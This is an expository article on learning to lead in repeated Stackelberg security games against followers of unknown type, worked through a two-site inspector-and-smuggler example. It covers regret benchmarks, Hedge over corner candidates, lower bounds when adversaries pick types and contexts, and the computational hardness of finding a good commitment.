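# Learning to lead against strategic followers of unknown type: when low regret is possible and when it is not

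## The repeated game, the follower types and the meaning of regret

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, announces a strategy and cannot go back on it. The other player, the follower, sees the strategy and then does whatever suits him best. Heinrich von Stackelberg described competing firms this way in 1934. The model is now also used in security, where the leader is an agency guarding a set of sites and the follower is whoever wants to attack one. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, name the US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the Los Angeles Airport Police among the agencies that use algorithms based on this model.

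An agency guarding a set of sites can compute its best strategy in advance if it knows what the attacker wants. Usually it does not know, and it faces a series of attackers who want different things. It can still learn, because it plays repeatedly and observes at least part of each attacker's response. But it has to guard the sites while it learns, and the losses from its mistakes can be small or very large, depending on how the attackers arrive and what the agency observes.

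### An inspector and a smuggler

Inspection games are older than their use in patrol planning. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis credit Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler with the first studies in the 1960s, which concerned violations of arms control treaties. The later version of the game involves a customs inspector and a smuggler. In *An infiltration game with time dependent payoff*, Thomas and Nisgav (1976) modeled a smuggler crossing a narrow strait guarded by a patrol boat and derived optimal strategies that were random for both sides.

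In a much smaller version of the game, an inspector can search one of two sites each night, A or B, and a smuggler picks one of them to attack. She searches A with probability p and B otherwise. If he attacks the site she is searching, she catches him, and she loses nothing and he earns nothing. If he attacks the other site, she loses 1 and he earns a at A or b at B. Attacking A therefore earns him a(1−p) on average, and attacking B earns him bp.

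Let a = 3 and b = 1, so that he values A more. If the inspector announces that she will always search the same site, he goes to the other and she loses 1. Now suppose she announces p = 3/4, so that she searches A three nights in four. His expected gain is 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 at A and 1 × 3/4 = 3/4 at B. If he breaks the tie by going to A, her average loss falls to 1/4.

Such an announcement of probabilities is a mixed strategy, and the leader's announced strategy, mixed or not, is her commitment. Commitment gives her an advantage that randomizing alone does not. If the two players chose at the same moment, she would still search A with probability 3/4 in equilibrium, but he would attack each site half the time and she would lose 1/2. Her probabilities are the same in both versions, but his reply is different. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves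 more generally that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

The inspector loses the advantage of commitment if she can back out. Once the smuggler has set off for A, she would like to search A for certain, and a smuggler who expects that will go to B instead. To gain from randomizing, she also needs the smuggler to see her probabilities but not the result of the draw. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives an example in which the leader earns 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to a single action, and up to 2.5 by committing to probabilities. Tossing a coin to choose which single action to announce earns her no more than 2, because the follower sees the result before he moves.

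The same distinction applies when the inspector picks the night's commitment itself at random, as learning algorithms often do. Suppose she tosses a fair coin to choose between p = 1/2 and p = 1, then announces the result. She still searches A three nights in four on average. But the smuggler attacks A when p = 1/2, giving her an expected loss of 1/2, and attacks B when p = 1, giving her a loss of 1. Her average loss is therefore 3/4, three times her loss from committing to p = 3/4.

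### Why the leader's payoff jumps

The follower's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff for him, given the leader's commitment. As the inspector raises p from 0 towards 3/4, the smuggler keeps attacking A and the inspector's loss falls steadily from 1 to 1/4. At p = 0.76, site A earns him 0.72 and site B earns him 0.76, so he moves to B. She searches B only 24 nights in a hundred, and her loss jumps to 0.76. Balcan and colleagues describe the leader's payoff as "not linear, convex, or even continuous" in her mixed strategy, which rules out the standard learning methods that rely on small changes having small effects.

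Her best commitment is exactly at the edge of the drop, so her payoff there depends on how the smuggler breaks ties. The inspection example follows the usual convention that he breaks them in the leader's favour. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, point out that this guarantees that an optimal commitment exists; under other conventions she may only be able to approach the best value. In most games she can get almost the same payoff without the convention. For example, at p = 0.74 the smuggler strictly prefers A, and she loses 0.26 instead of 0.25.

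The convention does hide how fragile the leader's optimal commitment can be. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one her optimal commitment is unique and is either a single action or unstable. A commitment is unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader strictly worse off. She can remove the tie by adjusting her commitment slightly, but her loss remains sensitive to small errors by the follower. At p = 0.74, for example, a smuggler who goes to B by mistake gives up only 0.04, but the inspector's loss rises from 0.26 to 0.74.

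### Types, contexts and what happens in a round

So far there has been one smuggler with known tastes. Now let there be two kinds. A follower's type is a complete description of his payoffs, and K denotes the number of types. Type 1 is the smuggler above, with a = 3 and b = 1. Type 2 has a = 1 and b = 3. He values B more, and attacks A only when p is below 1/4. With ties in the leader's favour, the inspector faces these losses:

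| Probability p of searching A | Type 1 attacks | Her loss | Type 2 attacks | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/4 | A | 1−p | A | 1−p |
| from 1/4 to 3/4 | A | 1−p | B | p |
| above 3/4 | B | p | B | p |

An inspector who knew each night's type in advance would play 3/4 against type 1 and 1/4 against type 2, and lose 1/4 every night. If she swapped the two, she would lose 3/4 every night.

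She does not know the follower's type in advance, but she may have information about it. *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Harris, Wu and Balcan, 2024) adds a context to the game, which is information that both players see before the round, such as the weather, traffic or the cargo on a flight. In that model, the context can change either player's payoffs. In the inspection example, the payoffs don't depend on the context, so it matters only if it helps predict the follower's type. A policy is a rule that assigns a commitment to every context, for instance "3/4 on dry nights, 1/4 on wet ones".

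A round then runs as follows.

1. Both players see the context, if there is one.
2. The leader announces her commitment.
3. A follower arrives, whose type she does not know. He sees the commitment and the context, and plays his best response.
4. The leader draws her action from the announced probabilities, and both players collect their payoffs.
5. The leader receives feedback and may change her commitment for the next round.

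With type feedback, she learns which type she has just faced, while with action feedback she sees only what he did. Balcan and colleagues call these full and partial information, and Harris and colleagues call them full and bandit feedback. Knowing the type is more useful, because she can then use the table above to work out what that smuggler would have done under every other commitment. An action only sometimes reveals the type. At p = 1/2, only type 1 attacks A and only type 2 attacks B, but at p = 0.9 both types attack B, so she learns nothing about which one she faced. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, by Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, uses a similar two-site game to show how one well-chosen commitment can reveal an attacker's type. Often only action feedback is available. Harris and colleagues give the examples of cyber attacks that nobody can attribute and successful poachers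 whom the rangers never see.

### Regret and its two benchmarks

Since even an inspector who knows every type loses 1/4 a night, total loss is a poor measure of how well she has learned. Regret is her total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of a benchmark, a strategy chosen with knowledge that she lacked. Write ℓ(p, k) for her loss when she commits to p against type k. If she played p₁, p₂, … and met types k₁, k₂, …, her regret against the best fixed commitment is

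Σ ℓ(pₜ, kₜ) − min over p of Σ ℓ(p, kₜ),

where both sums run over all T rounds. Writing zₜ for the context in round t and π for a policy, her regret against the best policy is

Σ ℓ(pₜ, kₜ) − min over π of Σ ℓ(π(zₜ), kₜ).

Both formulas evaluate the benchmark against the same types, which respond to the benchmark's commitments rather than repeat the attacks they actually made. Suppose type 1 comes every night, the inspector plays 3/4, and every attack falls on A. Always searching A would have done better against those same attacks, but the smuggler would have responded by going to B, and the inspector would have lost 1 every night.

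The best fixed commitment can lose twice as much as the best policy. Suppose the weather over four nights is dry, wet, dry, wet, and the smugglers are of types 1, 2, 1, 2. Any fixed p between 1/4 and 3/4 loses 1−p on each dry night and p on each wet one, for a total of 2. Any p outside that range loses more than 3/4 every night, so the smallest total loss from a fixed commitment is 2. The policy "3/4 when dry, 1/4 when wet" loses 1. If the pattern continues for 10,000 nights, the losses are 5,000 and 2,500. An inspector who plays 1/2 throughout then has zero regret against the best fixed commitment and a regret of 2,500 against the best policy.

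The policy benchmark also becomes harder to match as the number of contexts grows, because Harris and colleagues place no limit on how complicated the best policy may be. If no context ever recurs, for example because each one includes the temperature to several decimal places, the best policy in hindsight can prescribe the right commitment for each night separately, and it loses 1/4 a night whatever the smugglers do.

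### How fast regret grows

The most important property of regret is how it grows with T. If regret is linear, the leader falls short by the same amount per round however long she plays. A shortfall of 1/4 per round adds up to 2,500 over 10,000 rounds and 250,000 over a million. Square-root regret is on the order of 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 over a million, or 0.001 per round. The actual guarantees multiply √T by constants and by factors that depend on the size of the game, so regret over 10,000 rounds need not be close to 100. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round tends to zero. It can still lose a lot in total. In the weather example, an inspector who is no-regret against the fixed benchmark still loses about 5,000.

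Square-root growth in regret is generally close to the best possible. In *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(min{m, NK}·T) for a leader who has m actions and meets N followers per round, even if the types are drawn at random and she learns them after every round.

The inspection game illustrates the reason. Suppose one type appears 51% of the time and the other 49%, and the inspector does not know which is which. Playing for the rarer type loses her only 0.01 more a night than playing for the more common one, but the difference is hard to detect. After 2,500 nights, there is about a one in six chance that the rarer type has appeared more often. If she always plays for the type she has seen more often, her errors add up to a loss of about 12 units over 10,000 nights.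 If the run is a hundred times longer and the gap between the two frequencies is ten times smaller, the same calculation gives ten times the loss.

### Who chooses the sequence

Whether a leader can reach such rates depends on where the contexts and types come from. Harris and colleagues distinguish three cases, and the contexts and types may fall under different ones.

A sequence is stochastic if each entry is drawn independently from one fixed distribution that the leader does not know. With stochastic types and no contexts, the natural benchmark is the commitment that is best for the true distribution. A non-adaptive adversary chooses the whole sequence before the first round to harm the leader, and may know her algorithm. An adaptive adversary chooses each entry during the game and can react to everything that happened in earlier rounds.

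Knowing the algorithm already gives the adversary a great advantage. Suppose an inspector always prepares for the type she saw last, playing 3/4 after type 1 and 1/4 after type 2. An adversary who knows this alternates the types. After the first night she prepares for the wrong type every night and loses 3/4 each time, while any fixed commitment between 1/4 and 3/4 loses 1/2 on average. Over 10,000 nights her regret is about 2,500, even against the weaker of the two benchmarks. The adversary doesn't need to watch her play, because he can work out her moves beforehand. Adaptivity helps him further only when she picks her commitments at random or the contexts are random.

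### Two assumptions to begin with

The basic theory assumes that the leader knows every possible follower type and its payoffs, but not which type will come each night. She could therefore draw up the table above before the first night. Bollini and colleagues call this knowledge a "very stringent assumption", because it would require a defender to know the target preferences of every possible attacker, and they drop it.

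The theory also assumes that followers are myopic, meaning that each cares only about the current round. This is natural if every smuggler comes only once. A smuggler who expects to return has reason to think about what the inspector will learn from him. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies followers who accept a worse result now to mislead the leader.

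## Why a finite list of follower types makes learning possible

Suppose that there are no contexts, the leader knows the K possible types and their payoffs, an adversary picks the sequence of types, and the leader learns each follower's type after the round. Balcan and colleagues proved that she can then keep her regret against the best fixed commitment to the order of √T. Their proof replaces the infinite set of commitments with a finite list of candidates, which she can draw up before the first round. She then runs a standard learning algorithm on this list.

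### Why standard algorithms do not apply directly

Good algorithms for choosing repeatedly from a finite set of options have existed for decades. Blum and colleagues give the example of a commuter who picks one of several routes each day and then learns how long every route took. Even if an adversary sets the travel times, the commuter can keep his regret over T days to the order of √(T log M), where M is the number of routes.

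The inspector can choose any p between 0 and 1, so she has infinitely many options, which makes this bound meaningless. Researchers have extended the theory to infinitely many options when the loss is linear or convex in the choice. The inspector's loss is neither, because it jumps whenever a smuggler switches sites.

If the inspector considers only a grid of commitments, such as p = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, the best one on the grid can be much worse than the best overall, because her loss can jump when a follower switches sites. Suppose there is a third site where an attack does no harm, and one type of smuggler goes there only when p is between 0.742 and 0.748. No point on the grid falls in that interval, so she never finds the commitments that would make him harmless. A finer grid can miss a narrower interval in the same way. To choose her candidates well, she has to look at the values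 of p where followers switch sites.

### Best-response regions and their corners

In the inspection game, type 1 switches from A to B at p = 3/4 and type 2 at p = 1/4. These two points divide the commitments into the three intervals in the earlier table. Each interval is a best-response region, a set of commitments over which each type's best response stays the same.

With n sites, a follower cares only about the probability pᵢ that the leader guards each site i, not how she produces those probabilities. So an agency with 10 patrols and 30 sites can work with 30 coverage probabilities instead of about 30 million possible rosters.

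A follower's expected payoff from attacking site i is linear in pᵢ, so he prefers site i to site h when the commitment satisfies a linear inequality, meaning it lies on one side of a flat boundary in the space of commitments. He attacks site i if he prefers it to each of the other n−1 sites, so the commitments that lead him to attack it are those that satisfy all n−1 inequalities. They form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents.

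A best-response region is the intersection of such polytopes, one for each type, so it is also a convex polytope. Harris and colleagues note that there are at most n^K regions, one for each way of assigning a site to every type. Many of these assignments can have empty regions. The inspection game has 2² = 4 possible assignments but only three nonempty regions, because no p sends type 1 to B and type 2 to A.

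Inside a region the leader's loss doesn't jump. Suppose she plays the same commitment p in every round. Let cᵢ be the number of followers in the sequence whose type attacks site i in this region, and let Lᵢ(p) be her expected loss from an attack on site i. Her total loss is

Σ cᵢ Lᵢ(p),

where the sum runs over the sites. The counts cᵢ are the same everywhere in the region and each Lᵢ is linear, so the total is linear as well.

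A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner, also called an extreme point. From any other point, the leader can move in a straight line to a face without raising her loss, then do the same along faces and edges until she reaches a corner. Apart from a complication with ties, some corner is therefore at least as good as every other fixed commitment.

The sequence of types determines which corner is best, but the corners' positions depend only on the types' payoffs, which the leader knows. A finite list of types makes finitely many cuts and therefore finitely many corners.

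In the inspection game, let q be the share of smugglers who are of type 1. When p is between 1/4 and 3/4, the inspector's average loss is q(1−p) + (1−q)p. This equals 1/4 + q/2 at p = 1/4 and 3/4 − q/2 at p = 3/4. The only other corners are p = 0 and p = 1, where she loses 1 every night, so she only needs to compare 1/4 and 3/4. If q = 0.6, she loses 0.55 a night at 1/4 and 0.45 at 3/4, so the best fixed commitment is 3/4, which loses 4,500 over 10,000 nights. If q is below 1/2, the best is 1/4.

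### Ties and approximate corners

The example assumes that smugglers break ties in the inspector's favour. Balcan and colleagues assume only that each follower breaks ties consistently, so a region may not contain all of its corners. For example, if type 1 attacks B when he is indifferent, p = 3/4 belongs to the region where both types attack B, and the inspector can approach a loss of 0.45, but not reach it, by choosing p just below 3/4.

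The leader can replace a missing corner with a nearby point inside the region. At p = 0.74 and q = 0.6, the inspector loses 0.452 a night, which adds 20 to her total loss over 10,000 nights. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a substitute within distance ε of the corner adds at most 2ε to the loss each round, or 2εT over T rounds. Balcan and colleagues shrink ε in proportion to 1/√T, which keeps the total added loss to the order of √T. Harris and colleagues shrink it in proportion to 1/T, which keeps the total added loss to at most 1.

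Several regions can meet at one corner, and each may need its own substitute, which can multiply the length of the list of candidates by as much as n^K. Placing the substitutes closer to the corners doesn't lengthen the list.

### Hedge

The leader now chooses from a finite list of M candidates and can use the same kind of algorithm as the commuter. Balcan and colleagues' proof works with any algorithm whose regret is of order √(T log M). One such algorithm is Hedge, also called exponential weights, which works as follows.

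1. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, the leader draws a candidate with probability proportional to its weight and announces it as her commitment.
3. After the round she learns the follower's type and works out what every candidate would have lost against it.
4. She multiplies each candidate's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.

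Step 3 depends on type feedback. If she sees only which site the follower attacked, she has to estimate these losses, and the 2015 paper's guarantee weakens to order T^(2/3).

To see why Hedge works, follow the total weight of all the candidates. It starts at M. Let losses lie between 0 and 1, and let Lₜ be the leader's expected loss in round t, averaged over her random draw. Because e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2 for any x ≥ 0, round t multiplies the total weight by at most

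1 − ηLₜ + η²/2 ≤ e^(−ηLₜ + η²/2).

Write L for the sum of her expected losses over all T rounds. The total weight at the end is then at most M·e^(−ηL + η²T/2). Now let L* be the total loss of the best candidate. Its weight at the end is e^(−ηL*), and this cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln M)/η + ηT/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(2 ln M / T), and the regret is then at most √(2T ln M).

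For the inspector, M = 2 and the candidates are 1/4 and 3/4. Over 10,000 nights, the best learning rate is about 0.012, and her expected regret is at most 118, or about 0.012 a night. Suppose 60% of the smugglers are of type 1, spread evenly over time. She then plays 3/4 with a probability of about 76% after 1,000 nights and about 97% after 3,000.

Hedge also protects her from the adversary who alternates the two types, because one more smuggler of either type barely changes the weights. She plays each candidate about half the time and loses almost exactly 1/2 a night. Her total regret is about 4, compared with about 2,500 if she always prepares for the last type she saw.

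The proof makes no assumption about how the adversary chooses the types, except that he chooses them before seeing the leader's draw. Balcan and colleagues point out that the bound therefore also holds against an adaptive adversary, even one who knows the probabilities she will draw from. The leader must announce the candidate she drew, not the average of the candidates. In the inspection game the average would do no harm, because 1/4 and 3/4 belong to the same region. In larger games the candidates usually belong to different regions, and their average may lie in another region where the followers' responses are much worse for her.

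If the leader draws a new commitment every round, followers may not have time to observe it. Balcan and colleagues therefore suggest Follow the Lazy Leader, which has the same kind of guarantee but keeps each commitment for roughly √T rounds on average. Over 10,000 nights, that is on the order of 100 nights, long enough for an attacker to watch the patrols and work out his best response.

### An enormous list costs little regret

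In larger games the list of candidates is enormous. A corner in n dimensions is a point where n flat cuts meet, so the number of corners is at most the number of ways to choose n cuts. Each type contributes one cut for every pair of sites, which makes on the order of Kn² cuts for all K types. The limits on what the leader's resources can cover add up to about 2^n more. After allowing for the substitutes at missing corners, Balcan and colleagues get a list of length

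M of order (2^n + Kn²)^n · n^K.

With 10 sites and 5 types, this formula gives about 7 × 10^36 candidates. But M enters the regret bound, √(2T ln M), only through its logarithm, which is about 85. Over 10,000 rounds the bound is about 1,300, or 0.13 a round. Over a million rounds it is about 13,000, or 0.013 a round. If there were a million times as many candidates, the bound would rise by only 8%.

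The logarithm appears because the weights compound. The best of M candidates starts with 1/M of the total weight. Its weight relative to another candidate grows by a factor of e^η for each unit by which its loss is lower. It therefore needs an advantage of about (ln M)/η units to outweigh all the others together. Squaring the number of candidates only doubles this advantage.

Taking the logarithm of M in general gives

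ln M ≈ n ln(2^n + Kn²) + K ln n.

The first term is of order n² unless K is enormous. Balcan and colleagues round the whole expression up to n²K log(nK) and state their regret bound as

O(√(T n² K log(nK))).

For 10 sites and 5 types, the rounding raises 85 to almost 2,000. The bound is still polynomial in the number of sites and types, although the number of candidates is exponential in both.

### When the list of types is too long

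Balcan and colleagues also showed that the leader needs some limit on the types. For any number of rounds T, they constructed a game with fewer than 2^(T+1) types in which every algorithm has regret of at least T/2, even with type feedback.

Their game has three sites, here called left, middle and right. The leader loses 1 if the follower attacks left or right, even if she is guarding that site, and loses nothing if he attacks the middle. She can guard one site at a time. Guarding the middle would only discourage attacks there, so she guards left with probability p and right otherwise. Each follower type has his own interval of values of p. He attacks left if p is below the interval, right if p is above it, and the middle if p is inside it.

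Ordinary payoffs can produce such behaviour. For example, a follower might earn 1 from an unguarded site on either side, lose 3 if he meets a guard on the left, lose 1 if he meets a guard on the right, and always get 0 in the middle. He earns 1 − 4p on average at the left site, which is positive only if p is below 1/4. He earns 2p − 1 on average at the right site, which is positive only if p is above 1/2. He prefers the middle when p is between 1/4 and 1/2.

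In the first round the adversary tosses a coin to choose between a follower whose interval is the lower half of the range from 0 to 1 and one whose interval is the upper half. In each later round he halves the last follower's interval and tosses again to decide which half the next follower will have. The leader learns each follower's type after the round, so she always knows the two possible intervals for the next one. But she cannot predict the coin, and no p lies in both halves, so she loses at least 1/2 per round on average whatever she does.

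The best fixed commitment loses nothing because each interval lies inside the one before, so a point in the last interval is in all of them. If the first three intervals run from 0 to 1/2, from 1/4 to 1/2, and from 1/4 to 3/8, then p = 0.3 would have sent all three followers to the middle. The leader's expected regret is therefore at least T/2. Since this is an average over coin tosses, at least one sequence gives her regret of at least T/2, and the adversary could have fixed that sequence in advance.

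This result is compatible with the earlier guarantee, because the list of types in the construction grows with T. For a fixed list, the average regret per round still tends to zero as T increases. The construction also needs a very large number of types, about two million for a game of 20 rounds. By the last round of that game, the follower goes to the middle only if p lies in an interval less than a millionth wide. A real smuggler seems unlikely to respond so precisely.

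In the same game, a long but finite list of types causes far less regret than an unlimited one. K types have at most 2K switching points, which divide the range of p into at most 2K + 1 pieces, and Hedge needs only one candidate from each piece. Its regret is therefore at most √(2T ln(2K + 1)). With 10,000 types and 10,000 rounds, this is about 445, compared with the 5,000 that the adversary can force with unlimited types. The leader's guarantee becomes useless in this game only when the number of types is exponential in the number of rounds.

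The adversary's control over the order of the types is also essential, because he has to choose each interval inside the previous one. He couldn't do this if each type were drawn independently from one fixed distribution. In that case, Personnat and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret, with one follower per round, is of order √(min{K, m}·T) up to logarithmic factors, so adding types hardly increases this bound once there are more types than leader actions.

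### The difficulty of computing a good commitment

Hedge must update a weight for every candidate in every round, and no computer can update 10^36 weights. Balcan and colleagues set this problem aside. They treated lack of information as the main obstacle and asked whether an efficient algorithm exists.

The leader can compute her best commitment quickly when there is a single known type and each guard protects one site. For each site, a linear program finds the best commitment among those that draw the follower to that site, and she takes the best of the results. *Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2016) proved that the problem becomes NP-hard when there are many types, even if she knows exactly how common each one is. A method that was fast in every case could therefore also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

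Their proof turns a logic puzzle, satisfiability, into a security game. The puzzle has v variables that can be true or false and c clauses such as "x or not y", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. The game has one site for each variable and one for its negation. It also has a bonus site, where an attack earns the leader 1, and a punishment site, where an attack costs her an infinite amount. She has v guards and faces 3v + c equally likely types:

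- Each of 2v types watches one variable or negation site, and attacks the bonus site only if she guards the site he watches with certainty.
- Each of v types watches a variable and its negation, and attacks the punishment site if both have some chance of a guard.
- Each of c types watches the sites named in one clause, and attacks the punishment site if all of them have some chance of a guard.

Guarding a site with certainty corresponds to making that statement false. The leader can earn v/(3v + c) only by guarding exactly v sites with certainty without provoking an attack on the punishment site. She can do this only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for computing her best commitment would also solve the puzzle quickly.

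In ordinary two-player games, computing the best commitment is easy and computing a Nash equilibrium is believed to be hard. Conitzer (2026) points out in *Open problem* that security games with several types seem to reverse this, which is unusual. He and his coauthors have an algorithm that finds equilibria in these games and seems to be fast, but whether it always runs in polynomial time is still open.

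Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Learning in Auctions*, showed that learning does not avoid this difficulty, even though a learner never has to compute the best commitment and only needs her average loss to approach that commitment's loss. One can run the learning algorithm on a long random sequence of types, drawn from a distribution for which the best payoff is hard to compute. If the algorithm has low regret, its average payoff will be close to the best payoff, and it cannot be much higher because each type is an independent draw that the algorithm cannot predict. A fast no-regret algorithm would therefore approximate the best payoff quickly.

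This rules out fast no-regret learning wherever even a close approximation is NP-hard, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all problems in NP. The game built from the logic puzzle is hard to approximate in this sense, because the leader falls short of v/(3v + c) by at least 1/(3v + c) if the puzzle has no solution. A finite penalty of v + 1 at the punishment site would work as well as an infinite one.

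### Learning with imaginary followers

Daskalakis and Syrgkanis also found a way to learn without a list of candidates. Their method starts from a rule called follow the leader, in which the inspector each night plays the commitment that would have been best against all the smugglers so far. The "leader" in the rule's name is that commitment, not the inspector.

On its own, this rule fails against an adversary who alternates the types. Suppose the inspector plays 3/4 whenever the two counts are equal. If the adversary sends type 2 first, she prepares for the wrong type every night.

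The improved method adds imaginary followers to the count. For each type, the leader tosses a coin that comes up heads with a small probability h until she gets the first head, and she adds one imaginary follower of that type for each tail. She then plays the best commitment against the real and imaginary followers together, and repeats the tosses every round. With two types and 10,000 nights, the best choice of h gives an average of about 70 imaginary smugglers of each type, but the numbers vary widely. Adding or removing one real smuggler then rarely changes which commitment is best, and the adversary can no longer predict what she will play.

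The regret has two sources. Suppose first that the leader could include tonight's follower in her count before choosing. Over the real and imaginary followers together, she would then do at least as well as the best fixed commitment. The imaginary ones could distort her choices by at most their expected number, which is no more than K/h. In reality she has to choose before she knows tonight's type. But a real follower shifts the count exactly as one more imaginary follower would, and each additional imaginary follower is less likely than the last only by a factor of 1 − h. With payoffs between 0 and 1, her ignorance of tonight's type therefore costs at most h a round. The total is

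K/h + hT,

which equals 2√(KT) when h = √(K/T).

This bound does not depend on the number of sites. With 10 sites, 5 types and 10,000 rounds, it is about 450, compared with about 1,300 from the calculation for Hedge. When there are at least as many leader actions as types, the bound is the best possible up to a constant factor. In that case, the lower bound of Personnat and colleagues is of order √(KT) with one follower per round, and it also applies to adversarial types because an adversary can always draw the types at random.

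In every round, the method must still find the best commitment against a given collection of types, a problem that Li and colleagues proved NP-hard. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis assume an oracle, a subroutine that solves this problem. Any fast solver for a particular kind of game can serve as the oracle, and the method needs no list of corners.

When there are few types, the leader can build an oracle herself. If each guard protects one site, she can solve one linear program for each of the n^K ways to assign one of n sites to each of K types, and keep the best result. With 10 sites and 5 types, that is at most 100,000 linear programs a round. With 20 types, the maximum rises to 10^20, although the regret bound only doubles.

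## Why no algorithm succeeds when an adversary picks both contexts and types

The √T guarantee of Balcan and colleagues applies to games without contexts. When both players also see a context each round, the leader can try to match the best policy instead of the best fixed commitment. Harris and colleagues proved that an adversary who chooses both the contexts and the types can then make the leader's regret grow linearly with T, whatever algorithm she uses. This holds with only two follower types, even though the leader learns each follower's type after the round. The best policy in their proof is also very simple, playing one commitment when a single number is above a cutoff and another when it is below.

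### Guessing the side of a hidden cutoff

The proof starts from a guessing game called online linear thresholding. Before the first round, an adversary picks a secret cutoff between 0 and 1. In each round he shows the learner a point between 0 and 1, whose label is +1 if the point lies above the cutoff and −1 otherwise. The learner announces the probability g she places on +1. She earns g if the label is +1 and 1−g if it is −1, then sees the label. Anyone who knew the cutoff would earn 1 in every round, so her regret over T rounds is T minus her total earnings.

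Each label can narrow the interval that may contain the cutoff. If 0.3 was labeled −1 and 0.6 was labeled +1, the cutoff is between them, and she can label any point outside that interval with certainty. The adversary therefore shows her points inside the interval. Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, describe the simplest way to do this. He always shows the midpoint of the remaining interval and gives it the label she did not predict. She is wrong in every round, and he never contradicts himself because half of the interval remains possible after either label.

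If the learner's algorithm is deterministic, the adversary can work out her predictions and fix a suitable cutoff before the first round. If she randomises, he cannot predict her, but Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*, point out that randomising at most halves her expected number of mistakes. The adversary can toss a fair coin for each label, making all T tosses in advance, and then pick a cutoff that fits them. Any guess g earns the learner g or 1−g with equal probability, an average of 1/2, so her expected regret is T/2.

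An adversary who could choose each label after seeing the learner's prediction would be much stronger. Ben-David and colleagues credit Cover with showing in 1965 that such an adversary can force linear regret even when the benchmark is the better of just two fixed rules. The adversary with the coin doesn't need to see the learner's predictions.

The adversary needs a class of rules that lets him continue for as long as he likes. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the greatest number of rounds for which an adversary can choose contexts so that, whichever labels occur, some rule in the class fits them all. It is infinite for cutoffs between 0 and 1. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, describe it as well known that nobody can learn a class with infinite Littlestone dimension against an unrestricted adversary.

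### From guesses to commitments

Harris and colleagues then show that a leader with a no-regret algorithm could use it to win the guessing game. They construct a Stackelberg game in which the leader and the follower each have two actions. The leader commits to a probability x of playing action 1. A follower of type 1 plays action 1 and a follower of type 2 plays action 2, whatever the context and the commitment. The leader earns 1 if her action matches the follower's and 0 otherwise.

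A learner in the guessing game could use the leader's algorithm as follows.

1. The adversary shows her a point, and she gives it to the algorithm as the context.
2. The algorithm returns a commitment x, and she announces the guess g = x.
3. She learns the label, and tells the algorithm that the follower was of type 1 if the label was +1 and of type 2 if it was −1.

The leader earns x against type 1 and 1−x against type 2, the same as the learner earns by guessing g = x. The best policy plays action 1 above the cutoff and action 2 below it, and earns 1 in every round. The leader's regret in the Stackelberg game therefore equals the learner's regret in the guessing game. Since the learner's regret cannot grow more slowly than T, neither can the leader's.

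The followers in this game ignore the commitment, so the proof does not rely on the jumps in the leader's payoff that made the game without contexts difficult. The leader's only difficulty is predicting the type from the context. The theorem covers both adaptive and non-adaptive adversaries. It also covers action feedback, since a leader who sees less cannot do better.

### The same argument in the inspection game

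The argument also works when followers respond to the commitment. In the inspection game, let the context be a number between 0 and 1, such as the declared weight of the night's cargo, rescaled to that range. Type 1 comes if the context is above a cutoff, and type 2 comes otherwise. The inspector knows this rule except for the cutoff.

Each night's context is the midpoint of the interval that may still contain the cutoff, and a fair coin decides the type. The first four nights might go like this:

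| Night | Context | Coin | Type | Interval left for the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | heads | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | tails | 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | tails | 2 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | heads | 1 | 0.375 to 0.4375 |

A cutoff of 0.4, for example, fits all four nights. However long the game lasts, some cutoff fits every night so far.

The inspector sees the context before she commits, but both types remain equally likely. As in the earlier weather example, any p between 1/4 and 3/4 then loses 1/2 a night on average and any other p loses more, so she loses at least 1/2 whatever she does. The policy "3/4 above the cutoff, 1/4 below it" always prepares for the right type and loses 1/4 every night. Her expected regret is therefore at least

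T/2 − T/4 = T/4,

which is 250 over 1,000 nights and 2,500 over 10,000. As in the earlier coin-toss argument, some sequence of tosses causes at least this much regret, and an adversary who knows her algorithm can fix it before the first night.

The inspector can keep her regret to at most T/4 over T nights without learning anything. If she plays 1/2 every night, she loses exactly 1/2 a night whichever type she faces, and no policy loses less than 1/4 a night. No algorithm can guarantee regret below T/4, so the contexts and her observations cannot improve her worst-case regret.

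The earlier guarantee for Hedge still holds because it measures regret against the best fixed commitment. Over 1,000 nights of coin tosses, the best fixed commitment in hindsight loses about 494 on average, and an inspector who always plays 1/2 loses 500. Her regret is about 6 against the best fixed commitment and 250 against the best policy.

As in the earlier construction with an unlimited list of types, the adversary halves an interval every round. Two types are enough here because each interval requires only a new context, whereas the earlier construction required a new follower type.

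### Why learning comes too late

Harris and colleagues attribute the result to the adversary's ability to "hide" information about the follower's type in the context. Tonight's context determines tonight's type, but the inspector learns how only after she has committed to a strategy.

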